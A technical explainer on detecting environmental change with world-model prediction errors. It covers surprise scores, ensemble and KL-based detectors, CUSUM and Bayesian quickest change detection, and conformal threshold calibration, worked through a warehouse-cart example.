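Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that squared error and Shannon surprise rank outcomes in the same order when the predictions are normal distributions with constant variance. Squared error therefore works as well as Shannon surprise for ranking outcomes if an agent faces equal noise everywhere. The cart's noise depends on the floor, so the two measures can rank its outcomes differently.

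All these scores depend on σ being right. A model that predicts a spread of 0.6 m on every floor will miss real changes on dry ones, and a model that predicts 0.05 m will constantly raise false alarms. A designer can check σ by averaging z² over undisturbed runs, separately for each kind of floor. Each average should be about 1.

A low probability is still not quite the same thing as evidence of change. Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that an agent looking for an abrupt change should also ask how likely the outcome would be if there had been one. The Bayes factor surprise, which they take from a 2021 paper by Liakoni and colleagues, is the ratio

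p(y | something has changed) / p(y | nothing has changed)

Suppose the cart's errors after a change would have a standard deviation of 1 m. The likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the 0.5 m miss is after a change with how likely it is without one, is then 4.0 on the dry floor and 0.75 on the wet one. If changes happen about once in 1,000 stops, the dry miss raises the probability of a change from 0.1% to only 0.4%. The drawback of this score is that someone has to specify in advance what a changed world would look like.

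### Noise, model uncertainty and the nearest guess

The σ in these formulas describes noise, the variation that would remain however much data the model had. It does not include model uncertainty. If the cart has braked on a wet floor only three times, the model's estimates of μ and σ are unreliable, and a single network's output doesn't show this.

One common remedy is to train several networks and see how far apart their predictions are. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector on this idea called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). It works as follows:

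1. Five networks learn from different random resamples of the agent's normal runs. Given the current state and action, each predicts a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood.
2. At each step, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
3. After the action, it computes the squared difference between each draw and the actual next state, averaged over the readings.
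4. The score is the smallest of the 1,000 results.

The last step treats an outcome as normal if at least one prediction is correct. Noise makes each network's samples vary more, and model uncertainty makes the networks' predictions differ more from one another. Both kinds of variation make it more likely that some prediction is close to the outcome, so the score accounts for noise and uncertainty without a separate formula for each.

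Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a theoretical weakness, because with enough draws, one will land near almost any outcome. In the cart example, if all five networks agree, the nearest of 1,000 draws to the 0.5 m miss would typically be about 6 mm away on the dry floor and 1 mm away on the wet one. The dry-floor score is still higher, as it should be, but a serious miss now looks like an error of 6 mm. The researchers did not run into this problem in their own tests, where a draw had to match between 5 and 23 readings at once, so a chance match was much rarer.

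The study compared four ways to turn the same ensemble's predictions into a score, on four simulated control tasks with severe disturbances. The figures are AUROC.

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error among the draws | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of the outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Probability of an outcome at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
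| Variance of the draws | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The likelihood did nearly as well as the smallest error in Cartpole, which has 5 readings, and fell furthest behind in HalfCheetah, which has 23. Haider and colleagues explain that when a model predicts many readings at once, even normal outcomes have a very low likelihood, and tiny errors can dominate the result. An overconfident variance on one reading is enough to cause this, and the smallest error is less sensitive to it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* describes PEDM as the most robust of the action-conditioned baselines it tested.

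The variance of the draws did worst on every task. It measures how widely the predictions spread before the outcome is known, and Haider and colleagues suspect it did poorly because the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions. A more basic reason to expect poor results is that the spread depends only on the observation and the action, so it misses the same failures as an input-novelty detector. This fits the scores of 0.49 and 0.48. The spread is still useful for deciding how much weight to give a later surprise.

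### Bayesian surprise

The scores so far measure how badly a prediction failed. Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi proposed, measures how much an outcome changes a belief. As *Novelty or Surprise?* sets out, an observer begins with a prior distribution over possible models of the world, and each new piece of data turns it into a posterior distribution by Bayes' theorem. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For distributions q and p, this is

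D(q‖p) = Σ q(m) log [q(m) / p(m)]

which is zero when they are identical, and large when p gives little probability to something that q makes likely. Authors differ on whether the prior or the posterior goes first. Itti and Baldi named their unit the "wow", for a twofold change in the probability of one model.

Their standard example, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells, is a television showing static. Every frame is a random pattern and therefore extremely improbable, so the negative log-likelihood stays high. But after the first moments, the static no longer changes what the viewer believes, so Bayesian surprise falls. Subtracting the expected score, as with the cart, has much the same effect if the model already treats static as noise.

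Bayesian surprise has the opposite weakness, which *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes as stubbornness. As data accumulate, each new observation changes the belief less, so a rare but important anomaly may produce little surprise. Suppose the cart estimates its average stopping error on the dry floor. After 16 stops, the average is uncertain by 0.05 m, and a 0.5 m miss produces a Bayesian surprise of 0.17. After 400 stops, the same miss produces only 0.008, although its standardised error is about 2.5 both times. Modirshanechi and colleagues discuss a proposed correction, confidence-corrected surprise, which compares the current belief with the belief a learner with no earlier opinion would form from the new observation alone.

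Stubbornness is a problem for beliefs about fixed facts. A world model also has a belief about its present situation, which it forms afresh at every step. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an identity that links this kind of Bayesian surprise to the negative log-likelihood. If s is the hidden situation and o the observation, then

−log p(o) = D[p(s|o) ‖ p(s)] + U

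where U is how improbable the observation remains, on average, once the model has inferred the situation from it. The divergence is the part of the surprise that comes from having misjudged the situation. The static on the television is nearly all U.

### A threshold that the model computes for itself

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and normal data alone may not provide a good one. When Haider and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the largest error in their validation runs, its F1 score (which combines missed changes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 in Cartpole but 0.60 in HalfCheetah. When they used the average validation error instead, the score was 0.62 in Cartpole and 0.83 in HalfCheetah.

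Zollicoffer and colleagues object to hand-set thresholds on principle. Choosing one requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be, and they want to detect changes that nobody has anticipated. Their method uses quantities that DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images, already computes:

- x is the current image.
- h is a running summary of the past, which the model updates at each step from the previous h, the previous z and the previous action.
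- z is a compact code for the current situation, made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

The model produces two distributions for z. The first, p(z|h), uses only the history and the last action. The second, p(z|h,x), also uses the new image. The divergence between them is the Bayesian surprise, and training pushes it down. The method also runs the model with an empty history, h₀, as if the agent had just woken up. As long as nothing has changed, the following should hold:

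D[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ D[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − D[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer a guess from the image alone comes to the final answer than a guess from neither image nor history. When the model fits its surroundings, the history already accounts for most of what the image will show, so the image adds less than it would without the history.

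Suppose the rule is applied to a single variable with 32 possible values, and the model is certain of the value when it has both the history and the image. With neither, it gives that value a probability of 1/32, for a divergence of 3.47. With the image alone, it gives a probability of 0.8, for a divergence of 0.22. The right side of the rule is therefore 3.24. On a normal step, the model might give the value a probability of 0.9 from the history alone, so the surprise is 0.11 and there is no alarm. If a door that has always opened stays shut, that probability might be only 0.01. The surprise is then 4.61, which is above 3.24 and sets off the alarm.

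The alarm can also go off when the image is so strange that an estimate based on it alone is further from the final answer than a blind guess is. The right side of the inequality is then negative. The left side is a divergence, which is never negative, so the inequality fails regardless of the prediction from the history. This case is closer to input-novelty detection than to outcome prediction error.

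So the designer doesn't pick a number for the threshold, which changes with each observation. But the comparison is still a design choice, and its guarantee is weak. The proof assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the model's probabilities are correct. KL divergence is also not a true distance, so the inequality can fail even without novelty, as Zollicoffer and colleagues concede. They call the inequality an approximation that is useful for detection.

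### How well the inequality works

The researchers trained agents in three families of simulated environment: MiniGrid (small grid puzzles), Atari (old video games) and DeepMind Control (simulated bodies, seen through images). They then changed the environments and ran the agents without retraining. They compared the inequality with Danesh and Fern's RIQN and with a simpler method of their own, PP-Mare, which decodes one image from p(z|h) and another from p(z|h,x) and measures the average difference between their pixels. They tuned the settings of RIQN and PP-Mare for each environment.

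The clearest result is the inequality's low false alarm rate, which never exceeded 1% in unchanged environments. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid and averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control. The inequality was also about 500 times faster to compute than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in DeepMind Control.

In all 12 Atari changes, the inequality raised its alarm sooner than RIQN, and RIQN equalled its AUROC in only two. However, many of these changes are immediately visible. For example, the cars in Freeway turn black, or the two boxers swap places on the screen, and an input-novelty detector might have caught those too. Changes that alter what happens without changing how familiar things look are a better test of outcome prediction error, and the table gives AUROC for seven of them. For the inequality, AUROC measures only the surprise on the left side, since it needs no threshold.

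| Change | KL surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: every movement action reversed | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.890 |
| MiniGrid: the door no longer opens | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 |
| Walker: much more friction | 0.99 or more | 0.962 | 0.722 |
| Cartpole: much more joint damping | 0.770 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
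| Quadruped: much more joint damping | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 |

The reversed movements are close to a pure case of changed dynamics, and the surprise score separated them almost perfectly. With the stiffened Quadruped, all three methods performed near or below chance. Across the 24 DeepMind Control changes, the KL surprise had the higher AUROC in 17 and RIQN in 7. Five of those seven involved noise added to the observations, and RIQN detected low levels of this noise better than the KL surprise did in all four bodies.

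RIQN also detected five of the six Cartpole changes sooner than the inequality did. It took about 6 steps to detect a heavier pole, compared with about 50 for the inequality. But its false-alarm rate in Cartpole was as high as 68%, and a detector that goes off that often will usually go off soon after a change by chance. PP-Mare, with its tuned threshold, was also faster than the inequality, detecting SeaQuest's stronger gravity in 24 steps rather than 46 and the disabled boxing arm in 23 rather than 53. Doing without a hand-set threshold seems to make detection somewhat slower.

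How well the method works depends on the design of the world model. On Freeway, a version for a transformer-based model kept false alarms at 1% or less, but its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.88 on three changes where DreamerV2 scored 0.985 or more. Diffusion models that generate images directly have no z to compare, so the researchers had to use PP-Mare for them.

Another experiment shows how model uncertainty can be mistaken for a change in the world. An agent had learned to walk from the left of a map, through a door, to a goal on the right. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted a detection as correct only if it concerned the disabled goal. The inequality's accuracy was 0.49 because it also flagged the view of the doorway from the far side, which had always been possible but which the agent had never had a reason to look at. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after training from both sides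 of the map.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the policy's uncertainty was only weakly related to the surprise score, with or without a novelty, so it could not replace the score. They acknowledge that they tested only in simulation, because deliberately altering the real world is rarely practical, and that experimenters who know which changes are coming may unconsciously design for them.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses the same divergence for nearly the opposite purpose. The researchers found that in DreamerV3, the next version of the model, surprise rises with the amount of noise added to the sensors of simulated cars and robots. Their agent therefore treats high surprise as a sign of a bad sensor. It looks for the set of sensors whose readings best match the world model's prediction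 and ignores the rest. This works when a camera has failed, but on a newly polished floor the same rule could discard the readings that show the cart stopping too late.

### When the error does not track the physics

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a system for monitoring the risks of deployed AI that uses negative log-likelihood as its surprise score. The paper warns against treating surprise as a label for risk, because an unexpected event may be harmless and a harmful one may be statistically ordinary. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the error tracks violations of physics at all.

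Their main experiment concerns V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts learned features. It is a passive model, meaning that it takes no actions as input. The researchers rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half the clips the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other half it keeps falling. Stopping over the gap and falling through the platform are impossible, while the other two combinations are normal. The model received the first 12 frames of each clip, and the score was the average difference between its predicted features and the real ones over the next 36. The researchers rendered all four combinations for 256 versions of the scene in three colour treatments, giving 3,072 clips.

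Stopping produced the higher average error in both settings. Over the gap, stopping was impossible, so it correctly scored higher. On the platform, however, a ball that came to rest also scored higher than one that sank through solid matter. The kind of motion determined which event scored higher, regardless of whether it was physically possible.

The researchers then chose one threshold on 24 separate scenes and applied it unchanged to the clips in their original colours.

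| Setting | Possible event | False alarms | Impossible event | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Ball stops | 100% | Ball passes through | 45.7% |
| Gap | Ball falls through | 37.9% | Ball stops in mid-air | 0.8% |

Overall, the threshold flagged about 69% of lawful clips. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on possible and impossible events, was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80.7% over the gap but 27.1% on the platform, so testing only the gap would have made the detector seem to work fairly well.

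The failure resembles the wet floor example. The score is a raw distance between features, so it doesn't account for some motions being harder to predict than others. A score that did might have worked better, but Hristov and colleagues did not test one. Such a score would also need predictions of a stop above the platform but not above the gap, and it is unclear whether this model could supply them. On a separate set of videos, a simple classifier using V-JEPA 2's features could tell possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time.

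Two more findings come from passive video. The researchers tested a smaller V-JEPA 2 on 192 videos of colliding and toppling objects. When they replaced short stretches of video with a single frozen frame, the average error rose, although nothing in those stretches moved. Shifting the colours or darkening the picture throughout a stretch lowered the error. In both tests the encoder saw the whole stretch before the model made its prediction, so these results are weaker evidence about true forecasts than the falling-ball result.

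The researchers also tested three action-conditioned models, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which are closer to what an agent's monitor would use. They kept the outcome fixed and gave each model the correct action, no action or the reversed action. Wrong actions raised the error in all three, which is encouraging for a monitor.

But colour affected these models as well. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, the researchers changed colours without moving any objects. In one comparison, where recolouring and reversing an action were matched for the size of the visible change, recolouring raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050 and the reversed action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. In 233 of 256 episodes, LeWorldModel's error was larger when the block was painted the agent's blue than when it was painted an unfamiliar orange. Colour identifies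 the objects in this task, so some of this sensitivity may not be a fault.

Hristov and colleagues did not run the stopping-and-falling test on the action-conditioned models, so their results do not show that such a model's error would rank impossible outcomes below possible ones. They do show that even when a model responds to the action, a large error does not necessarily mean the dynamics have changed. Running an input-novelty detector alongside the model can help rule out a change in appearance.

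### Controls worth copying

A designer can adapt most of the checks in Hristov and colleagues' study to a monitor without much trouble. For the cart, they would look something like this:

- Check that the wrong action raises the error for a recorded outcome, much as Hansen and Wang did by swapping actions.
- Change the lighting or repaint the shelves without changing the floor, and compare the rise in the score with the rise from a real change in braking. Measure each rise from its own normal baseline. In PushT, DINO-WM's error was already 0.219 for moving scenes with the correct action and 0.062 for still ones, so comparing the final scores made the reversed action look worse than the recolouring.
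- Replace the video with a frozen frame. If the score stays high, something other than motion is producing it.
- Find one movement that is normal in one setting and wrong in another. For example, a long roll after braking is normal on a wet floor and abnormal on a dry one. The score should be higher wherever the movement is wrong.
- Choose the threshold on one set of runs, then apply it unchanged to new scenes, and report false alarms and misses for each setting separately.

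Hristov and colleagues regard the last two as decisive for any claim about physical surprise. They tested one family of computer-generated scenes with few cameras and colours, so the error rates themselves would not carry over to a warehouse, where a designer would have to measure them again.

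## Deciding when surprise has grown enough to raise an alarm

A threshold that works for a single test can produce too many false alarms when a monitor repeats the test at every step. Suppose the surprise score exceeds the threshold on 5% of normal steps. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the warehouse can tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 stops. If the cart's stopping distances follow a bell curve, a monitor that checks each stop separately must ignore any stop shorter than 2.74 m. On the polished floor, where the average is 2.2 m, only about one stop in 300 is that long, so the alarm sounds after about 300 stops on average.

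Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this kind of check a Shewhart chart in their review of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. It has the best possible chance of detecting a change on the step where it happens, which makes it a reasonable choice for large, sudden changes. But it ignores earlier stops, so a run of slightly long ones never adds up to an alarm.

### Adding up the evidence

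The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. For each outcome y, it computes a log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ = log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

which is positive if the outcome fits the changed world better and negative if it fits the old one better. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, and the change moves the average by δ standard deviations, this becomes

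ℓ = δz − δ²/2

where z is the standardised error from the previous section. The polish moves the cart's average by one standard deviation, so ℓ = z − 0.5. A stop of 2.1 m, halfway between the old and new averages, counts for nothing. A stop of 2.2 m adds 0.5, and a stop of 2.0 m subtracts 0.5.

If the monitor knew that any change must have happened just before stop k, it could add up ℓ from stop k onwards and compare the total with a threshold. It doesn't know k, so it uses whichever starting point gives the largest total:

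Wₙ = max over k of (ℓₖ + … + ℓₙ)

The total for "no change yet" is zero, so Wₙ is never negative. The monitor doesn't need to store all the past stops to find this maximum. The best total up to now either extends the best total up to the previous stop or starts again from nothing, so

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. Five stops might go like this:

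| Stopping distance | 2.05 m | 2.30 m | 2.15 m | 1.95 m | 2.40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from this stop, ℓ | −0.25 | +1.00 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +1.50 |
| Running total, W | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

On the old floor, ℓ averages −0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. On the polished floor it averages +0.5, and the total climbs. Without the reset at zero, 1,000 normal stops would take the total down to about −500, and the cart would need another 1,000 stops on the polished floor to get back to zero.

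### How fast detection can be

Every such test trades false alarms against speed. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of steps between them when nothing has changed. Speed is measured by the detection delay, the number of steps between a change and the alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that Page wanted a test that was easy to use and performed well, and did not set out to prove it optimal.

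The proof came from Gary Lorden in 1971. He judged each test by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the worst possible time for the change and the worst possible run of outcomes before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. He showed that when the average run length is long, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

ln(average run length) / D(new‖old)

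where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old outcome distributions. He also showed that CUSUM achieves it. Veeravalli and Banerjee credit later work by Moustakides with proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, and not only when false alarms are very rare.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, explains the formula intuitively. After the change, each observation adds D units of evidence on average. To keep false alarms as rare as the designer wants, the test must accumulate ln(average run length) units before it stops, so the delay is that total divided by D.

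For two bell curves with the same spread, D is δ²/2, which is 0.5 per stop on the polished floor. With one false alarm per 10,000 stops, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18 stops, compared with about 300 for the check on single stops.

A more exact approximation by the statistician David Siegmund allows for the total usually jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. For a shift of one standard deviation, with b = h + 1.166,

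average run length ≈ 2(eᵇ − b − 1)

average delay ≈ 2(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)

Setting the first line to 10,000 gives a threshold h of about 7.35, and the second line then gives a delay of about 15 stops. This can be shorter than Lorden's lower bound of 18 because his formula is exact only in the limit, as false alarms become extremely rare. The 15 stops are also a worst-case average, for a change that comes when the total is at zero. The total never falls below zero, and if earlier outcomes have raised it, the alarm comes sooner.

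A designer who doesn't want to use Siegmund's formula can set h to ln(10,000), or 9.21, a threshold that Veeravalli and Banerjee give as certain to be high enough. By Siegmund's approximation, this threshold is much higher than necessary. False alarms would come about once in 64,000 stops, and the delay would be about 19 stops.

The table repeats the calculation for other shifts, with one false alarm per 10,000 stops and a CUSUM designed for each shift.

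| Shift in average stopping distance | Divergence per stop | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.031 | 295 stops | 153 stops |
| 10 cm | 0.125 | 74 stops | 49 stops |
| 20 cm | 0.5 | 18 stops | 15 stops |
| 60 cm | 4.5 | 2 stops | 2 stops |

By Lorden's formula, halving the shift multiplies the delay by four. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, adding only 2.3/0.5, or about 5 stops, to the delay for the polished floor. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also concludes that faint changes in financial data take longest to detect. A monitor of this kind therefore reports a failed brake quickly and a slightly worn one slowly, and no better way of adding up the same errors would change that.

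These delays are averages, and single cases vary widely. Xie and colleagues show a simulated series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, too small a change to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 steps later, though the average delay at that threshold is nearly 250 steps by Siegmund's approximation. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at step 112.

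### When nobody knows what the change will look like

A world model's predictions give p_old, but p_new is unknown because the next change might add 5 cm or 60 cm to the cart's stopping distance.

The simplest solution is to assume a size for the shift. A CUSUM for bell curves then amounts to subtracting δ/2 from each standardised error and adding up the results. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture by Bourazas (2026), gives 0.5 as the common default for δ/2, which aims at a shift of one standard deviation. Overestimating the shift delays detection more than underestimating it. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM designed for a 20 cm shift takes about 3 stops to detect one of 60 cm, only about one more than the best possible. It takes 73 stops to detect a 10 cm shift and about 520 to detect a 5 cm shift, compared with 49 and 153 for tests designed for those sizes. Shifts smaller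 than half the assumed size leave ℓ negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero even after the change.

A bias that hardly matters in a single prediction can make CUSUM useless, because the test adds up the errors. If nothing has changed but the world model underestimates every stopping distance by 5 cm, the effect on the test is the same as a real shift of 5 cm. By the same arithmetic as before, false alarms then come about every 520 stops instead of every 10,000. With a bias of 10 cm, they come about every 73 stops.

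This version of the test also detects changes in only one direction. If a new floor covering made the cart stop short, the total would stay near zero. The usual solution is to run a second CUSUM for shorter stops. Two tests give about twice as many false alarms as one, but raising both thresholds by about 0.7 offsets the increase.

Instead of assuming a size, the monitor can estimate it from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio test looks for the starting point and the size of shift that together fit best. For the cart, the evidence from the last m stops comes to

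m × (average standardised error)² / 2

and the alarm goes off if this exceeds a threshold for any m. Eight stops that average 20 cm too long and 32 stops that average 10 cm too long both count for 4. Searching over sizes also gives noise more ways to look like a change, so the threshold has to be higher than for a CUSUM with the right size. In general there is no simple running total either, and the monitor has to recalculate for every possible starting point. Xie and colleagues describe versions that consider only a recent window. The window has to be long enough for the smallest change of interest, and 30 stops would be too few for a shift of 5 cm. They also describe a mixture test, which takes a weighted average over the possible sizes instead of choosing the best one.

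*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proposes preparing for the worst case. The designer specifies a range of possible distributions before and after the change, finds the pair that is hardest to tell apart, and runs an ordinary CUSUM for that pair. For example, a designer who cares only about shifts of 10 cm or more would run a CUSUM for a 10 cm shift. This test detects the change more slowly than one designed for the actual change, but the paper gives an upper limit on the extra delay when false alarms are rare.

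Many monitors do not use likelihood ratios. Danesh and Fern, for example, ran a CUSUM directly on their network's prediction errors, with a threshold of 0.01 and a "drift" of 0.0018 that has the same role as δ/2. This is sensible, but Lorden's result no longer applies. The designer also cannot work out the false alarm rate from the threshold alone, and has to measure it on normal data.

The drift term, an amount subtracted from the score at each step, is essential. The surprise above expectation from the previous section, (z² − 1)/2, averages zero when the model is right. Without the drift term, its running total would not tend to fall and would reach a threshold of 7.35 in one or two hundred normal stops. On the polished floor the same score averages 0.5, so the designer could subtract 0.25, halfway between the two averages.

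The formulas above also assume that errors are independent. Xie and colleagues explain that the theory extends to outcomes that depend on the past, as long as p_old and p_new are predictions given everything observed so far. A good world model makes such predictions. But if the model doesn't account for, say, the heavy loads the cart carries every Monday morning, its errors will follow a pattern and the total will climb every Monday.

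### Assuming a rate of change

CUSUM makes no assumption about how often the world changes. The Bayesian alternative, which Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s, starts with a probability ρ that a change happens at any given step. After each outcome, the monitor updates the odds that a change has already happened:

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × p_new(y) / p_old(y)

The test raises an alarm when the probability that a change has happened passes a threshold. If ρ and both distributions are right, a threshold of 95% means that at most 5% of alarms are false. Under the same conditions, if the threshold makes the false-alarm probability exactly equal to the allowed limit, no other test that meets the limit has a shorter average delay.

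Suppose changes happen about once in 1,000 stops, and the cart now makes a series of 2.3 m stops, each 2.7 times as likely on the polished floor as on the old one. The probability of a change is only 19% after five such stops, but it rises to 83% after eight and 97% after ten.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this test for a shift of one standard deviation and a change rate of one in 100. The average delay was 6.9 steps when they allowed a 12% chance that the alarm came before the change, 13.9 steps at 0.56%, and 18.6 steps at 0.056%. As with CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 steps to the delay.

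This probability is easier to use than a CUSUM total, because an operator can weigh an 83% chance that the floor has changed against the disruption of stopping the cart. However, someone has to choose the change rate ρ, usually with little to base it on. The choice hardly matters for a large shift. With a rate of one in 1,000, the assumed rate adds 0.001 per step to the evidence, while each stop on the polished floor adds 0.5. But for a shift of 1 cm, each stop adds only 0.00125, so nearly half of the case for an alarm would come from the assumed rate.

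### Limiting false alarms over a whole episode

Even with an average run length of 10,000 stops, a false alarm can come much earlier. Xie and colleagues note that the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so there is about a 10% chance of one in the first 1,000 stops. For a robot that works in episodes, it is more natural to limit the chance of any false alarm during one episode. In the tests of CheckVLA, the household robot monitor described earlier, an episode lasted 390 steps on average. Limiting the chance to 5% over an episode of that length would correspond to an average run length of about 7,600 steps, but finding the threshold that achieves this would require knowing how the scores behave from step to step.

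Conformal calibration avoids the problem by setting the threshold from whole episodes. Liu and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Run the robot with the monitor recording but unable to intervene, and keep only the episodes that succeed. Divide them into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the risk score at each step t.
3. For each episode in the second group, find the largest value of (rₜ − μₜ)/σₜ at any step, where rₜ is the risk score. This is the furthest the episode ever rose above normal.
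4. Sort these n values from smallest to largest. Let q be the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.
5. During use, raise an alarm at step t if the risk score exceeds μₜ + q × σₜ.

They used 400 episodes in the second group and an α of 5%, so q is the 381st smallest value. If a new successful episode comes from the same source as the 400, its largest value is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if it is among the top 20, which has a probability of 20/401, or just under 5%.

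This argument doesn't require normal distributions, a correct world model or independent steps. Taking one value per episode also accounts for repeated testing within an episode of any length. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration episodes. With fewer, the position in step 4 is past the end of the list, and only an infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 400 episodes, the true rate for a given set will usually be within about one percentage point of 5%, and with 100 episodes, within about two. Liu and colleagues measured 4.8% on separate episodes.

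The main assumption is that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes in every way that affects the score. Even harmless changes can violate this assumption. When the researchers kept the same threshold but added small disturbances that rarely affected the task, such as camera jitter or a briefly blocked view, the rate of unnecessary alarms rose to 6.5%.

Another limit is that the guarantee covers only the first alarm in an episode that would have succeeded anyway. Liu and colleagues state that it does not cover missed failures, repeated alarms or the robot's safety after a repair. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. CheckVLA's rate of timely detection is an experimental result that the guarantee does not ensure.

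Repeated testing is also a problem across episodes. If the cart makes 40 deliveries a day and each is an episode, a 5% limit allows an average of two false alarms a day. The test also doesn't carry evidence from one episode to the next, so it could miss a slightly slippery floor, which might raise the score a little in every delivery but never past the threshold. A CUSUM that continues across deliveries could detect this, so there is a good case for using it alongside the per-episode test.

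### A guarantee about detection

Prashant and colleagues aim instead to guarantee a limit on how many changes the detector misses. They train five networks that each compress and then reconstruct the agent's next state, given the current state. The reconstruction error is small for transitions that were common in training. To set the threshold, they record the errors over many steps in the training environment. If the designer will accept missing 5% of changed transitions, the threshold is the value that 5% of these errors fall below. The detector flags a transition if all five networks' errors are at or above the threshold.

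This threshold is very low. A normal transition goes unflagged only if at least one of its five errors is in the lowest 5%. That can happen for at most a quarter of normal transitions, so the detector flags at least three quarters of them. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also produces a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false positives.

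The guarantee also needs the assumption that changed transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones. The threshold comes only from errors in the unchanged environment, which cannot show how large errors will be after a change. The assumption is plausible, but in the previous section's falling-ball experiment, one model's error was sometimes smaller for an impossible event than for a possible one. Even with this assumption, the 95% holds only for a single network. When all five must agree, the assumption ensures only 75%, which is also the minimum false positive rate. A detector that flagged changed and unchanged transitions equally often would therefore meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to single transitions and does not limit false alarms over an episode.

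The score itself separated changed from unchanged environments fairly well. The researchers tested it on 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. They left the environment unchanged in half of the episodes, and in the rest they either altered physical properties such as gravity or randomly disturbed the agent's actions. The table gives AUROC for detecting these changes. PEDM is the ensemble method described in the previous section, and DEXTER is a detector that extracts features from the series of observations.

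| Task | Prashant and colleagues' method | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The advantage was not uniform, as DEXTER did better at detecting disturbed actions in every task except LunarLander. Prashant and colleagues also found that reconstructing the state two steps ahead made detection more accurate but increased the delay.

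### When normal errors change during an episode

No single threshold on the raw error suited both the dry floor and the wet one. The same problem arises within an episode when normal scores differ between parts of the task. Suppose a robot's risk score is normally about 0.1 while it drives, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and about 0.5 while it grips an object, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A constant threshold of 0.8 would be high enough for gripping, but a driving score of 0.4, which is 15 standard deviations above normal, would not set off the alarm.

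If the designer uses conformal calibration to set a constant threshold from the highest score in each successful episode, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the high scores during gripping determine the threshold, so the monitor misses most problems during driving. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract μₜ from the score and divide by σₜ before they calibrate. With q = 3, the threshold in the example would be 0.16 during driving and 0.8 during gripping. In their tests, a constant threshold gave more false alarms and detected fewer disturbances in time, although that version also lacked conformal calibration.

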